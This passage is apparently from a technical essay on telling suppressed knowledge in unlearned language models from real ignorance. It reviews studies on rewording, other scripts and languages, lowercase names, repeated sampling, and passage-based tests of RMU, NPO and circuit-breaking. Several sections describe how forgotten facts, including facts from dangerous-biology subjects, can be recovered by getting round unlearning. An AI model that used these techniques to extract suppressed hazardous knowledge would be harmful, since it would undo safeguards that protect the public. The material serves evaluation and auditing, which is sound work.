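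All versions of a given size began with the same knowledge, so the reward largely determined what a model did instead of answering. Balbastre and colleagues measured only behavior, and they warn that their results don't rule out someone recovering the facts. With the rubric reward in particular, it seems likely that the models still had those facts.

### Ordinary models that recognize more than they write

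A model may also recognize an answer that it doesn't write when nobody has removed anything. Gekhman and colleagues measured this in three ordinary models, using a definition of knowledge based on ranking. For each question they paired every correct candidate answer with every wrong one and counted how often the correct one scored higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

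The score can be the probability that the model generates the answer, the probability that it outputs "True" when asked to check the answer, or the output of a probe applied to its internal activations. The table gives Gemma-2 9B's scores for the question about who produces the Volvo B58 bus.

| Candidate | Correct? | Writing it | Calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
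| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Across all models and question types, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the *K* of the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so it varies widely even among ordinary models. Checking also gave a higher *K* than writing in every comparison. An outsider can ask a model to check an answer through an ordinary interface, so observing this part of the gap doesn't require access to the model's internals.

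The Volvo example also shows how such a check can mislead. The model was just as likely to call "BMW Group" true as "Volvo Buses". If a tester offered only "Volvo Buses", the model would very probably call it true, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it knew the fact. The check is informative only if the tester also offers plausible wrong answers.

Some of the gap between checking answers and writing them has nothing to do with memory. A model may accept several right answers but seldom write the rarer ones, as with the different phrasings of Saint Helena. For example, a model asked for a noble gas is much more likely to name helium than oganesson, though both are correct (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*).

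They propose correcting for this by also asking the model for a *wrong* answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure that helium is a noble gas and 90% sure that oganesson is. If it thinks helium fits the request, it names helium half the time. If it thinks oganesson fits, it names oganesson 1% of the time. These rates are the same whether the request is for a right answer or a wrong one. These invented numbers give the following probabilities.

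| Answer | Asked for a right answer | Asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 9 |
| Oganesson | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 9 |

The model's tendency to name helium cancels out, leaving odds of nine to one that each gas is a right answer. The correction is only approximate because real models may have different tendencies in the two cases, and they get little training in giving wrong answers on purpose.

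Even so, the correction helped when Rodriguez and colleagues had Gemma-2 9B score examples of categories, such as kinds of fruit. The model gave a correct example a higher raw probability than an incorrect one 67% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Correcting with the request for a wrong answer raised this to 81%. Correcting with the probability of the answer given no question, which takes less computation, raised it to 78%. Neither correction required training, so the model could already tell the answers apart better than its raw probabilities suggested. However, Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models are better at checking answers than writing them, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

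For suspected suppression, the answers that matter are correct ones the model would rarely write. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that writing and checking should agree across all candidate answers, including those the model did not produce. The gap between checking and writing answers may also grow as models improve. *UQ* (2025) reports that the ability to check answers to hard questions grows faster than the ability to produce them, although the trend became noisier when the researchers added two more models.

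### One right answer in a thousand

If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* in each reply, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent replies is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model gives an answer once in a thousand tries on average, a sample of a thousand replies has a 63% chance of including it. A tester who samples enough will therefore find many right answers that a single reply would miss. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their results, because a model whose most likely reply discloses nothing may still disclose facts when someone samples from it.

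Ordinary models, with nothing removed, do this too. The three that Gekhman and colleagues tested gave the right answer first on 21% of questions and at least once in a thousand samples on 44%. On roughly 23% of the questions, they were wrong at first but right at least once later.

Many of those later successes may have been lucky. A model that could only narrow the answer to 500 manufacturers and picked among them at random would name the right one at least once in a thousand tries 86% of the time. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the thousand samples, accuracy rose only to 24%. So even a classifier with access to the model's activations failed to pick out most of the rare right answers.

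A rare correct answer is stronger evidence of stored knowledge when there are many plausible answers. If a model gives the right private phone number once in a thousand replies, it has almost certainly stored the number, because a guess is very unlikely to be right. A correct year of birth or name of a large company could easily be luck, so the tester would need to know how often a reference model that was never trained on the fact gives the same answer.

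Even when a model's success can't be luck, it doesn't show whether the knowledge was suppressed or was always weak. Unlearning might have reduced an answer's probability from 60% to 1%, or the model might have seen the fact only a few times and never given it more than 1%. One control is to ask about equally well-known facts in neighboring subjects. If the model gives those readily but produces the suspect facts only once in a hundred replies, something about its training was different for that subject. But a data filter that missed a few documents on the subject would have the same effect, because the model would still have seen far fewer documents on it than on the others.

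### Which failures point to suppression

Fluent wrong answers are the least useful evidence for distinguishing suppression from weak knowledge, since ordinary models give them even about facts they can recognize. An exception would be errors that all fit the same wrong person, like those of the model edited to treat Stephen King as Donald Trump. Weak knowledge would be unlikely to produce such consistent mistakes.

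Nonsense is stronger evidence of suppressed knowledge if the model writes it about one subject but writes normally about others. A model that had merely learned little virology should still be able to write coherent sentences about it. The tester should ask the same kind of question about several other subjects, because some models write badly about everything.

Refusals confined to one subject also suggest deliberate training, provided the model doesn't refuse equally often about obscure matters it has no reason to know. But a developer who really did filter the data may also train the model to refuse, as a precaution. The refusals would then look the same whether or not the model had the knowledge.

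Nonsense answers are similarly limited as evidence. If a model trained on filtered data wrote nonsense about dangerous biology after circuit-breaking, a tester could correctly infer that someone had tampered with it but be wrong to conclude that it had much suppressed knowledge.

To show that the knowledge is still there, the tester also needs to find that the model recognizes answers more often than a comparable model never trained on the subject. Recognition above that level, together with refusals or nonsense when the model writes about the same subject, is much better evidence of suppression than recognition with fluent mistakes, which is common in ordinary models. Refusal-based methods such as DPO are the most likely to produce recognition with refusals or nonsense, because they barely affect multiple choice. RMU reduces recognition to chance and also damages written answers, so testing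 an RMU model with these two formats may show clear damage without revealing what the model still knows.

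## Answering some wordings of a question and not others

Rewording a question changes much less than switching its format. However the question about Stephen King's birth year is worded, the model still has to write "1947" and the grader still checks for it. So if a model answers one wording correctly and fails another, the cause can't be visible answer options or a different scoring method.

Whether a failure suggests suppression depends on which wordings fail. Suppose a developer has trained a model to stop answering "When was Stephen King born?", and the model fails that question but gives the right year when someone asks when the author of *Carrie* was born. Suppression is the obvious explanation, because the model can still produce the fact but fails on the wording used in the unlearning. Now suppose a model fills in the right year after "Stephen Edwin King (born September 21," but fails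 every ordinary question about his birth. It has probably memorized a piece of text, or learned the fact too weakly to use it elsewhere, and suppression isn't needed to explain the failures.

An outsider usually doesn't know which wordings the developer used. The best guess is a plain question that names the subject, because unlearning datasets such as TOFU consist largely of such questions. One or two facts that fit either pattern are weak evidence, because ordinary models also give different answers to different wordings.

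### How much wording matters in ordinary models

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 phrasings for 38 kinds of fact. Every model they tested had poor consistency, though the models were much more consistent on some kinds of fact than on others. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) describes the test as a form of cloze, or fill-in-the-blank. A model counts as consistent if it picks the same answer for every phrasing, even if that answer is wrong.

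Newer models still have this weakness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent answers across paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions in multiple-choice benchmarks.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the best baseline for written answers in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models, none among the strongest of 2026, on factual and mathematical questions. A language model paraphrased each question, and they dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks on its meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The models always gave their most likely reply, so random sampling could not explain any differences.

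Rewording the questions barely changed average accuracy, but it changed many individual results. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Its result (right, wrong or not attempted) changed with the wording on 30% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, another set of factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when each question was scored by its most common result across the wordings. The most common result differed from the original one on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

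An ordinary model will often get a question wrong but answer a paraphrase of it correctly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that an unlearned model answered some paraphrases correctly when it got the original question wrong. This is a sign of suppression only if it happens more often than in a comparable ordinary model.

Many of these changes also have little to do with knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its result changed with the wording on 47% of the questions. Most of those changes must be between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

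The same problem affects an attempt by Faghih and colleagues to recover hidden knowledge. They had models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of the seven models got more questions right. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Paraphrasing seems mainly to have made it more willing to answer. GPT-4.1 is a better example of recovery, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 points with hardly any increase in wrong ones.

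Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one wording as evidence of latent knowledge, which in some cases credits a model with another 30% of the questions. But each extra wording, like each extra sample, gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so a tester who tries twenty wordings on a suspect model should try the same twenty on the reference model. The two models should also be of similar size, because the larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than the smaller ones.

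### Facts learned in only one wording

A model may fail to answer a reworded question because it never learned the fact in a form that the new wording could retrieve. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people. They trained some models on one sentence per fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", and others on three paraphrases of it. They then gave each model the beginning of a sentence and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct ending. The table compares results for wordings used in training with results for new wordings.

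| Model | Wordings per fact in training | Probability in a trained wording | Probability in a new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | One | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2 7B | Three | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3 8B | One | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 8B | Three | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2 2B | One | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Three | 0.95 | 0.61 |

When a model was trained on one sentence stating a fact, the probability it gave to the correct answer fell by half or more in a new wording, although nobody had suppressed the fact. Some of the remaining probability may come from guessing, since a father and son usually share a surname. Training on three wordings narrowed the gap considerably, though the extra sentences may also have helped by repeating the fact.

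A private detail that appears on a single web page is probably like the facts that appeared in only one sentence. If a model can complete the original text but can't answer a question about the detail, it may never have been able to recall the detail from any other wording.

More training text in general also seems to make models more consistent. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of an older model, RoBERTa, trained on between a million and about 30 billion tokens. Consistency across paraphrases rose with the amount of text, though the test used reasoning problems rather than factual questions.

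When a model answers a question but fails its paraphrase, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) takes the more generous view that the model may well have the fact but fail to give it reliably. It is hard to establish directly what a model knows, but the difference between the two readings matters little here because both describe weak knowledge.

How a model learned a fact also affects how well it forgets that fact. Wu and colleagues found that unlearning worked better on models trained on several paraphrases, even when tested with new wordings. A fact learned in one wording is therefore harder to remove cleanly, and even before unlearning, the model answers some wordings of a question about it much better than others.

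These results make it more informative when a model does worse on the wording used in training than on a new one, because ordinary learning favors the training wording. If a model first scores 0.95 on the training wording and 0.47 on a new one, and a tester later finds scores of 0.05 and 0.30, something other than weak learning has lowered the score on the training wording in particular.

### Measuring what unlearning leaves behind

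A tester who can run all the models involved can separate leftover knowledge from ordinary sensitivity to wording. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned many versions of three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on unlearning datasets that include TOFU. For each version, they fine-tuned a matching model on the same data without the forget set. As a reference that was never trained on the forget set, the matching model is fairer than the original model that Joshi and colleagues used.

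They define residual access as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Each *p* is the average probability that a model gives the correct answers when asked in a certain way, adjusted for the answers' length. *p_FT* comes from the fine-tuned model before unlearning, *p_U* from the same model after unlearning, and *p_O* from the never-trained reference, which they call the oracle. The denominator is what training on the facts added, and the numerator is how much of that addition is left. An *R* of 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing, and an *R* of 0 means that the model now matches one that never trained on the facts. (A negative *R* means that unlearning pushed the answers below the reference.)

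The numbers below are invented.

| Wording | Before unlearning | Never-trained reference | After unlearning | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question used in unlearning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Rewording 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rewording 2 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Both rewordings leave the correct answer at 0.40, compared with 0.14, but only Rewording 1 shows a real leak, with 40% of what the model had learned remaining. Rewording 2 makes the answer easy to predict even for a model that never trained on the fact, so its 0.40 reflects almost no remaining knowledge.

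Such high reference scores are quite possible on TOFU, where the answers are often full sentences that repeat part of the question. Imagine a ten-token answer in which eight tokens are predictable, at 0.95 each, and the two that carry the author's name have a probability of 0.01 each. The length-adjusted probability is

$$\left(0.95^8 \times 0.01^2\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.38$$

for a model with no idea of the name.

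*R* is less reliable when training added little. If *p_FT* is 0.12 and *p_O* is 0.07, a change of 0.01 in *p_U* changes *R* by 0.2. Skow and colleagues therefore exclude the cases where training added the least from some of their comparisons.

### Does a new wording reopen the fact?

One of their examples concerns an invented author born in Baku in 1987. After unlearning, the correct answer had a probability of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me the full name" and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name". The two prompts also gave the date and place of birth in opposite orders. Skow and colleagues don't give the probabilities before unlearning or the reference scores for this example, so *R* can't be calculated, and the first prompt may already have done better before unlearning.

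For broader evidence, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite TOFU's 4,000 questions using a linguistic scheme with 25 types of paraphrase, one of which leaves the wording unchanged as a control. Not every type suits every question, so this produced 52,916 versions. They then compared the types in pairs. A type wins if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability for that type's version of a question than for the other's. The table shows the nine types they ranked, before and after unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO.

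| Type of paraphrase | What changes | Wins before | Wins after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | The use of verbs such as "can" or "might" | 77.7% | 67.6% | −10.1 |
| Subordination | How clauses fit inside one another | 54.5% | 58.8% | +4.3 |
| Sentence modality | For example, a question becomes a request | 53.7% | 58.1% | +4.4 |
| Synonym, general | A word with the same meaning | 52.1% | 47.4% | −4.7 |
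| Synonym, in context | An expression that means the same here | 53.0% | 45.7% | −7.3 |
| Discourse structure | How information is spread over clauses or sentences | 37.3% | 44.2% | +6.9 |
| Synthetic/analytic | One word becomes several, or the reverse | 45.3% | 43.4% | −1.9 |
| Voice | For example, active becomes passive | 38.8% | 43.0% | +4.2 |
| Word order | The order of words or phrases | 37.6% | 41.7% | +4.1 |

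The ranking of the nine question types after unlearning mostly reflects ordinary sensitivity to wording. Skow and colleagues emphasize that modal-verb questions leave the answer most accessible after unlearning, and these rank first in all three model families. But they also ranked first before unlearning, by a wider margin, and the top three types are the same before and after. Across all nine types, win rates before unlearning account for about 79% of the variation in win rates afterwards, or 57% when modal-verb questions are excluded.

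An effect of unlearning is more likely to show up in the changes. Both kinds of synonym lost ground, while all five types that rearrange the sentence, including turning a question into a request, gained ground. This would make sense if forgetting were strongest for questions close to the unlearned wording, since swapping a synonym leaves most of a question intact. The modal verbs fit this explanation less well, because they also leave most of a question intact but still gained ground. The changes are small, each pair of types shares only 12 to 92 questions, and the results have no error bars, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

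Win rates also can't show how much knowledge is left. They always average about 50%, and one wording would still beat another if unlearning had reduced both probabilities to almost zero. Calculating *R* separately for each type from the same data could show how much is left.

### Other scripts and other languages

The clearest evidence that forgetting can depend on how a question looks comes from Hindi. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters, with the answers in the usual Devanagari script. One example question asked which genre an author mainly writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

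This case is much stronger than the Baku one because the probabilities before unlearning are available. The reference score is still missing, but it matters less here because *R* is at least 0.94 unless the never-trained model gave the answer a probability above 0.5 in Devanagari. An *R* that high would mean nearly all of the learned knowledge was still accessible.

The effect also appeared in 16 runs that covered two model families, two unlearning methods, and both scripts for training and testing. When the test used the same script as the unlearning, SimNPO cut the probability of the answer about 420 times more than when the scripts differed, and RMU cut it about 3,900 times more.

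This result adds to the earlier explanation that unlearning lowers the probability of particular answer tokens. The answers were always in Devanagari, so their tokens never changed, and the forgetting depended on the tokens of the question. Skow and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested block particular forms of a question without affecting its meaning. That holds for scripts, but it may not extend to English paraphrases, because a change of script replaces nearly every token in the question and few paraphrases replace that many.

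Translation is the most distant kind of rewording, and a model can fail on a translated question for the same two reasons. Fine-tuning in one language raised the probability of the correct answers by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were in another language. So a model that can't answer a question in Swahili may never have been able to, even if it learned the fact well in English.

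Unlearning also spread unevenly across languages. RMU removed essentially all of the learned knowledge in the language used for unlearning and 91% when only the question was in another language, but only 64% when the answer was too. In the worst language, 75% remained on average. Models that had learned the facts in six languages still fully disclosed 55% of the answers across the six after unlearning in English alone. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%.

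### Why forgetting has to cover every wording

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe unlearning as asymmetric. The facts to forget are few, but each has to stay forgotten however a question is worded, and the possible wordings are countless. The facts to keep include everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. If training covers too few wordings, the model can still give the fact when asked in other ways. Training that doesn't clearly separate the fact from what the model should keep damages related knowledge.

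They built a test called SUITE around four real subjects, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each subject has 25 facts, and each fact has three kinds of question:

- A direct question names the subject, for example by asking how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- An indirect question leaves out the name and asks about "the disaster of January 1986" instead.
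- A reverse question supplies the fact and asks for the subject, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.

Every question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant gets the model to disclose it. The table shows the share of Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B still disclosed after unlearning with direct questions only. JensUn++, the team's own method, trains the model to refuse.

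| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% |

After unlearning with RMU, the model disclosed 19 of the 25 facts only when the question avoided the shuttle's name, and at most one only when the question used it. A test with only direct questions would have made RMU look successful. Before unlearning, the indirect questions had not brought out any fact that the direct ones missed. Ordinary sensitivity to wording can't explain this change, and neither can weak knowledge, since indirect questions require an extra step of reasoning and should be harder. This is the first of the two patterns, in which the model fails the direct question but answers the indirect one, and it is strong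 evidence of suppression.

The reverse questions are weaker evidence, although their scores are more dramatic. Few shuttles have broken apart, so a model could name the Challenger without recalling the 73-second figure. The original model answered all 25 reverse questions but only 23 of the direct ones, which suggests that some reverse questions can be answered without the fact.

RMU's scrambling failed, as expected, on prompts that looked unlike the forget texts. The trigger in this case seems to have been the name itself. Peleg and colleagues found that every capitalized "Challenger" set off the scrambling, but lowercase "challenger" did not. When they asked the RMU model which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", it only repeated the word "Answer".

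An outsider could use both findings to test a model. They could ask about a suspect subject by name, then in lowercase, then by description, and count the facts the model gives for only one version. If neither version is easier, an ordinary model should split these facts about evenly, so a strong tilt towards the description would be suspicious. They could also ask harmless questions that contain the name, such as how to spell it. Data filtering might well leave a model ignorant of the disaster, but it probably wouldn't stop the model from spelling the name, so a failure there would suggest suppression. The method should work best for a person or event with a distinctive name, because a broad subject such as virology has no single name to avoid. The evidence here comes from one small model and 25 facts.

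Training on more wordings closed the gap for some methods. When Peleg and colleagues used both direct and reverse questions for unlearning, along with a more carefully chosen set of facts to keep, the model's disclosures on reverse questions after NPO fell from 92% to zero. After RMU, the model still disclosed 68% of the facts on direct or indirect questions. The wider training also helped protect neighboring knowledge. With direct questions alone, most methods had erased the model's knowledge of the shuttle's earlier flights or cut it to a fraction.

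JensUn++ did best with the wider training. After unlearning all four subjects in turn, Llama disclosed 3% of the facts across every kind of question, including role-play prompts and new questions in French and Spanish. It refused in normal sentences and wrote no gibberish. A tester who compared wordings on that model would find almost no gap, whether or not the facts were still in its weights.

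## Questions that come with the answer in a passage

All the tests so far ask a model to recall a fact. A tester can instead put the fact in the prompt, for example by giving the model a short passage that says Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine, in 1947, and then asking when he was born. A model that can understand the passage should answer correctly even if it knows nothing about King. If it answers incorrectly, a missing fact can't be the reason, because the passage supplied it. Something must be interfering with how the model reads about King or how it answers.

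| State of the knowledge | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses | Right |
| Weak | Right for some questions | Right |
| Suppressed by scrambling the whole subject | Wrong | Wrong |
| Suppressed for certain questions only | Wrong on those questions | Probably right |

### Biology questions with and without the abstract

O'Brien and colleagues built a test like this to find out whether a filtered model could still use dangerous material that a search tool had found for it. They took 1,000 abstracts from papers on the dangerous topics and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, but hard for a non-expert without it and trivial with it. The models answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

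O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores in a bar chart and otherwise describe them only in words. Filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts but did much better with them, coming close to the unfiltered model. Filtered models that also underwent circuit-breaking, which scrambles the processing of text on the subject, did badly even with the abstract in the prompt.

Guessing can't explain much of the filtered models' improvement. They scored well above chance on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions but close to chance on the new questions, which probably contain fewer clues to the answer. Claude wrote the new questions under instructions to put the correct answer at a given letter and to avoid making it the longest option.

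The filtered models with and without circuit-breaking should have had the same gaps in knowledge and vocabulary, because both kinds were trained on filtered data. Only the circuit-broken models failed to use the abstracts, so circuit-breaking must have caused the failure.

Like nonsense answers, this failure is evidence of tampering but not of stored knowledge, because these models had little dangerous knowledge to suppress. The unfiltered model with circuit-breaking did have that knowledge, and it would presumably fail in much the same way.

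The choice of passages may also have made the interference unusually easy to see. The abstracts came from the WMDP-Bio forget set, and the circuit-breaking probably used those papers too. If so, the test gave the models the same texts they had learned to scramble. A news article on the same subject might cause less interference.

### When unlearning damages reading or writing in general

A model that reads poorly on every topic will also fail the passage test. Joshi and colleagues therefore compared forgotten and retained authors, using the invented authors in TOFU. They combined the answers about each author into one passage, had ChatGPT-4 rewrite it, and put it before the questions. They reasoned that unlearning shouldn't matter when the answer is in the prompt, so a gap between the two groups would be a sign of suppression.

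The table shows their results for Llama-2 7B with the passage in the prompt. Written answers have ROUGE scores.

| State | Written answers, forgotten authors | Written answers, retained authors | Multiple choice, forgotten authors | Multiple choice, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 0.42 | 0.42 | 91% | 89% |
| Trained on them | 0.57 | 0.57 | 71% | 71% |
| Gradient ascent, 24 steps | 0.36 | 0.36 | 76% | 76% |
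| Gradient difference, 24 steps | 0.51 | 0.54 | 68% | 68% |
| KL minimization, 24 steps | 0.55 | 0.56 | 73% | 72% |
| Gradient ascent, 30 steps | 0.21 | 0.27 | 75% | 72% |
| Gradient difference, 30 steps | 0.17 | 0.26 | 67% | 69% |
| KL minimization, 30 steps | 0.46 | 0.47 | 74% | 74% |

After 30 steps of gradient difference, the score for written answers about forgotten authors had fallen from 0.57 to 0.17, although every answer was in the prompt. Without a control, this would look like strong evidence of suppression. But the score for retained authors also fell, from 0.57 to 0.26. We can separate the two effects by subtracting one fall from the other:

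$$I = (s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}})_{\text{forgotten}} - (s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}})_{\text{retained}}$$

Here *s* is the score with the passage, and *I* is the part of the fall specific to the authors the model was supposed to forget. Using the unrounded scores, *I* is 0.395 − 0.304 = 0.091, so about three quarters of the fall was not specific to those authors.

Most of the damage from unlearning seems to have been to the model's writing, although Joshi and colleagues conclude that it hurt comprehension. The same 30 steps lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten authors only from 71% to 67%, which is within the margin of error for 200 questions. The model could still pick the right answer about as well as before but could no longer write it. A tester who finds a failure in written answers should therefore repeat the questions as multiple choice, or ask the model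 to copy a sentence from the passage.

ROUGE is also a poor measure of reading comprehension. Giving the never-trained model the passage raised its ROUGE score on written answers only from 0.40 to 0.42, but it raised multiple-choice accuracy from 59% to 91%, so the model could clearly read the passage. The ROUGE score may have risen so little because ROUGE penalizes short answers. For example, a passage about an author named Carmen Montenegro opens with a 16-word sentence giving her full name, sex, birthplace and year of birth. If that sentence were the reference answer, the reply "Carmen Montenegro" would be correct but would contain only two of its 16 words.

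The largest fall in multiple-choice accuracy happened before any unlearning. Training Llama-2 on the authors lowered its score with the passage from 91% to 71%, so it became worse at finding the facts in a passage even though it had learned them. Perhaps training on thousands of short questions made it worse at using long prompts. Phi-1.5 showed a smaller fall, from 91.5% to 84.5%. Evidently, fine-tuning can make a model worse at reading even when it isn't meant to suppress anything.

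### Choosing passages for comparison

To rule out general damage, the tester needs equally difficult passages on a subject that nobody had reason to suppress. The retained authors are a useful control, but they are similar to the forgotten ones because the model learned about both in the same training and in the same style. If unlearning had damaged the model's ability to read about any author, scores for both groups would fall and the damage would look general. Passages about geology, for example, would show whether the damage extends beyond authors.

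O'Brien and colleagues used LAMBADA as a partial control. It asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The filtered models scored between 47% and 54%, and the unfiltered model scored 47%, so filtering did not harm this kind of reading. Circuit-breaking did only minor damage to general abilities, so it is unlikely that the circuit-broken models failed the biology test because they could no longer read.

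But predicting a word, as LAMBADA requires, is quite different from answering a technical question about an abstract. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team trained two of the models on extra multiple-choice questions, so the scores depend on more than reading ability. A closer control would use the same instructions to write questions from abstracts in another science.

Geology or astronomy would probably be a safer choice than general biology. WMDP collected 66,360 papers on general biology, and if the harmless texts used in circuit-breaking included them, the model might read that subject better than others. The filter also affected general biology. In a labelled test set, about 42% of the documents that the blocklist flagged were not about the dangerous topics.

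The two sets of questions are equally difficult if an unaltered model scores about the same on both, with and without the passages. Matching their length is not enough. Difficulty also depends on whether the wrong options appear in the passage. In the sample question about Carmen Montenegro, the passage contains her name but not the other three, so a model could answer by matching words. If the biology passages contained all four options and the geology passages only the right one, the biology questions would be harder for a reason unrelated to suppression.

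### When the model doesn't know the words

A filtered model may have good general reading comprehension but lack the vocabulary for a particular passage. The blocklist includes "Taq DNA polymerase", "in situ hybridisation" and "inactivated vaccine". The model could still have learned one of these terms from documents that contained no other listed term, but it would have been trained on much less technical writing on the subject.

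Suppose a passage says that Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme used to copy DNA, remains active at 95°C. A model could answer "Which enzyme remains active at 95°C?" by matching the words. "Which enzyme is thermostable?" has the same answer, but answering it also requires knowing that "thermostable" means able to withstand heat. A model without that knowledge may fail even though the passage contains the fact and no knowledge has been suppressed.

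Some of the questions from O'Brien and colleagues probably have this problem. They meant the answers to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, but they told Claude to write a PhD-level question that required "solid background knowledge". This may be why, when both had the abstracts, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that the best performance may come from combining the passage with the model's existing knowledge.

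The unfiltered model could also have scored higher without reading any better, because it can fall back on memory. If a model finds the answer in the passage with probability *r*, and otherwise does as well as it would without the passage, its accuracy is

$$a = r + (1-r)c$$

where *c* is its accuracy without the passage. Suppose two models both find the answer 70% of the time. If one scores 25% without the passage and the other 45%, they will score 77.5% and 83.5% with it. The six-point difference comes entirely from what they knew beforehand.

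The best control for vocabulary is a set of passages from another specialized field with equally unfamiliar terms. The tester could also add a short glossary or ask questions that only require copying a word. Either change should help an ignorant model that has trouble with the vocabulary. It should help a circuit-broken model much less, and a glossary might even hurt by adding more text that triggers the scrambling.

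### When a suppressed model reads normally

Success with a passage doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. The unfiltered model in the biology test did well when given the abstracts. Any model with normal reading comprehension should pass, whether or not it has the facts in its weights.

Some unlearned models pass almost as easily. After 24 steps of gradient difference, Llama-2 matched the never-trained model on written answers without the passage, but its fill-in-the-blank score suggested that much of the knowledge remained. With the passage, its score on written answers fell only from 0.57 to 0.51, and its multiple-choice accuracy from 71% to 68%. A tester who compared only written answers with and without the passage could easily have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge but could find the answer in the passage.

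This is most likely when the suppression depends on particular questions or words. In the RMU model that Peleg and colleagues tested, the capitalized name "Challenger" set off the scrambling. That model might well fail on a passage that names the shuttle but read it normally with the name removed. A tester should try both versions, and do the same with passages on another subject to check whether removing names makes any passage harder.

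A passage containing a deliberate mistake could provide better evidence of stored knowledge. Suppose the passage says that King was born in 1951, and the tester asks for his year of birth without listing any options. A model that knows nothing about King can rely only on the passage, so it should answer 1951. If the suspect model gives the correct year, 1947, much more often than a reference model never trained on facts about King, it has very probably stored that year.

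A model that follows the passage may still know the right year. Ordinary models may also correct such mistakes, so an answer of 1947 would show that the model knows the year but not that anyone had suppressed that knowledge. To check for suppression, the tester would need to compare how often the model corrects mistakes about this person with how often it corrects similar mistakes about equally well-known people whom nobody had reason to remove.

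## Telling suppression from ignorance with several formats together

Suppose a developer says that it kept biological-weapons material out of a model's training data, and an outsider finds that the model scores 30% on multiple choice and 40% on cloze. Knowledge tests normally show the reverse, so the outsider may suspect suppression. To get from the gap to that conclusion, the outsider needs four premises:

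1. The two formats ask for the same facts, and the model is unlikely to have learned those facts from harmless text.
2. The scores allow for chance and for shortcuts in the options.
3. A comparable model that never trained on the material does not show such a gap.
4. The tested model does not show such a gap on subjects that nobody touched and that it knows equally well.

### What goes wrong if a premise is false

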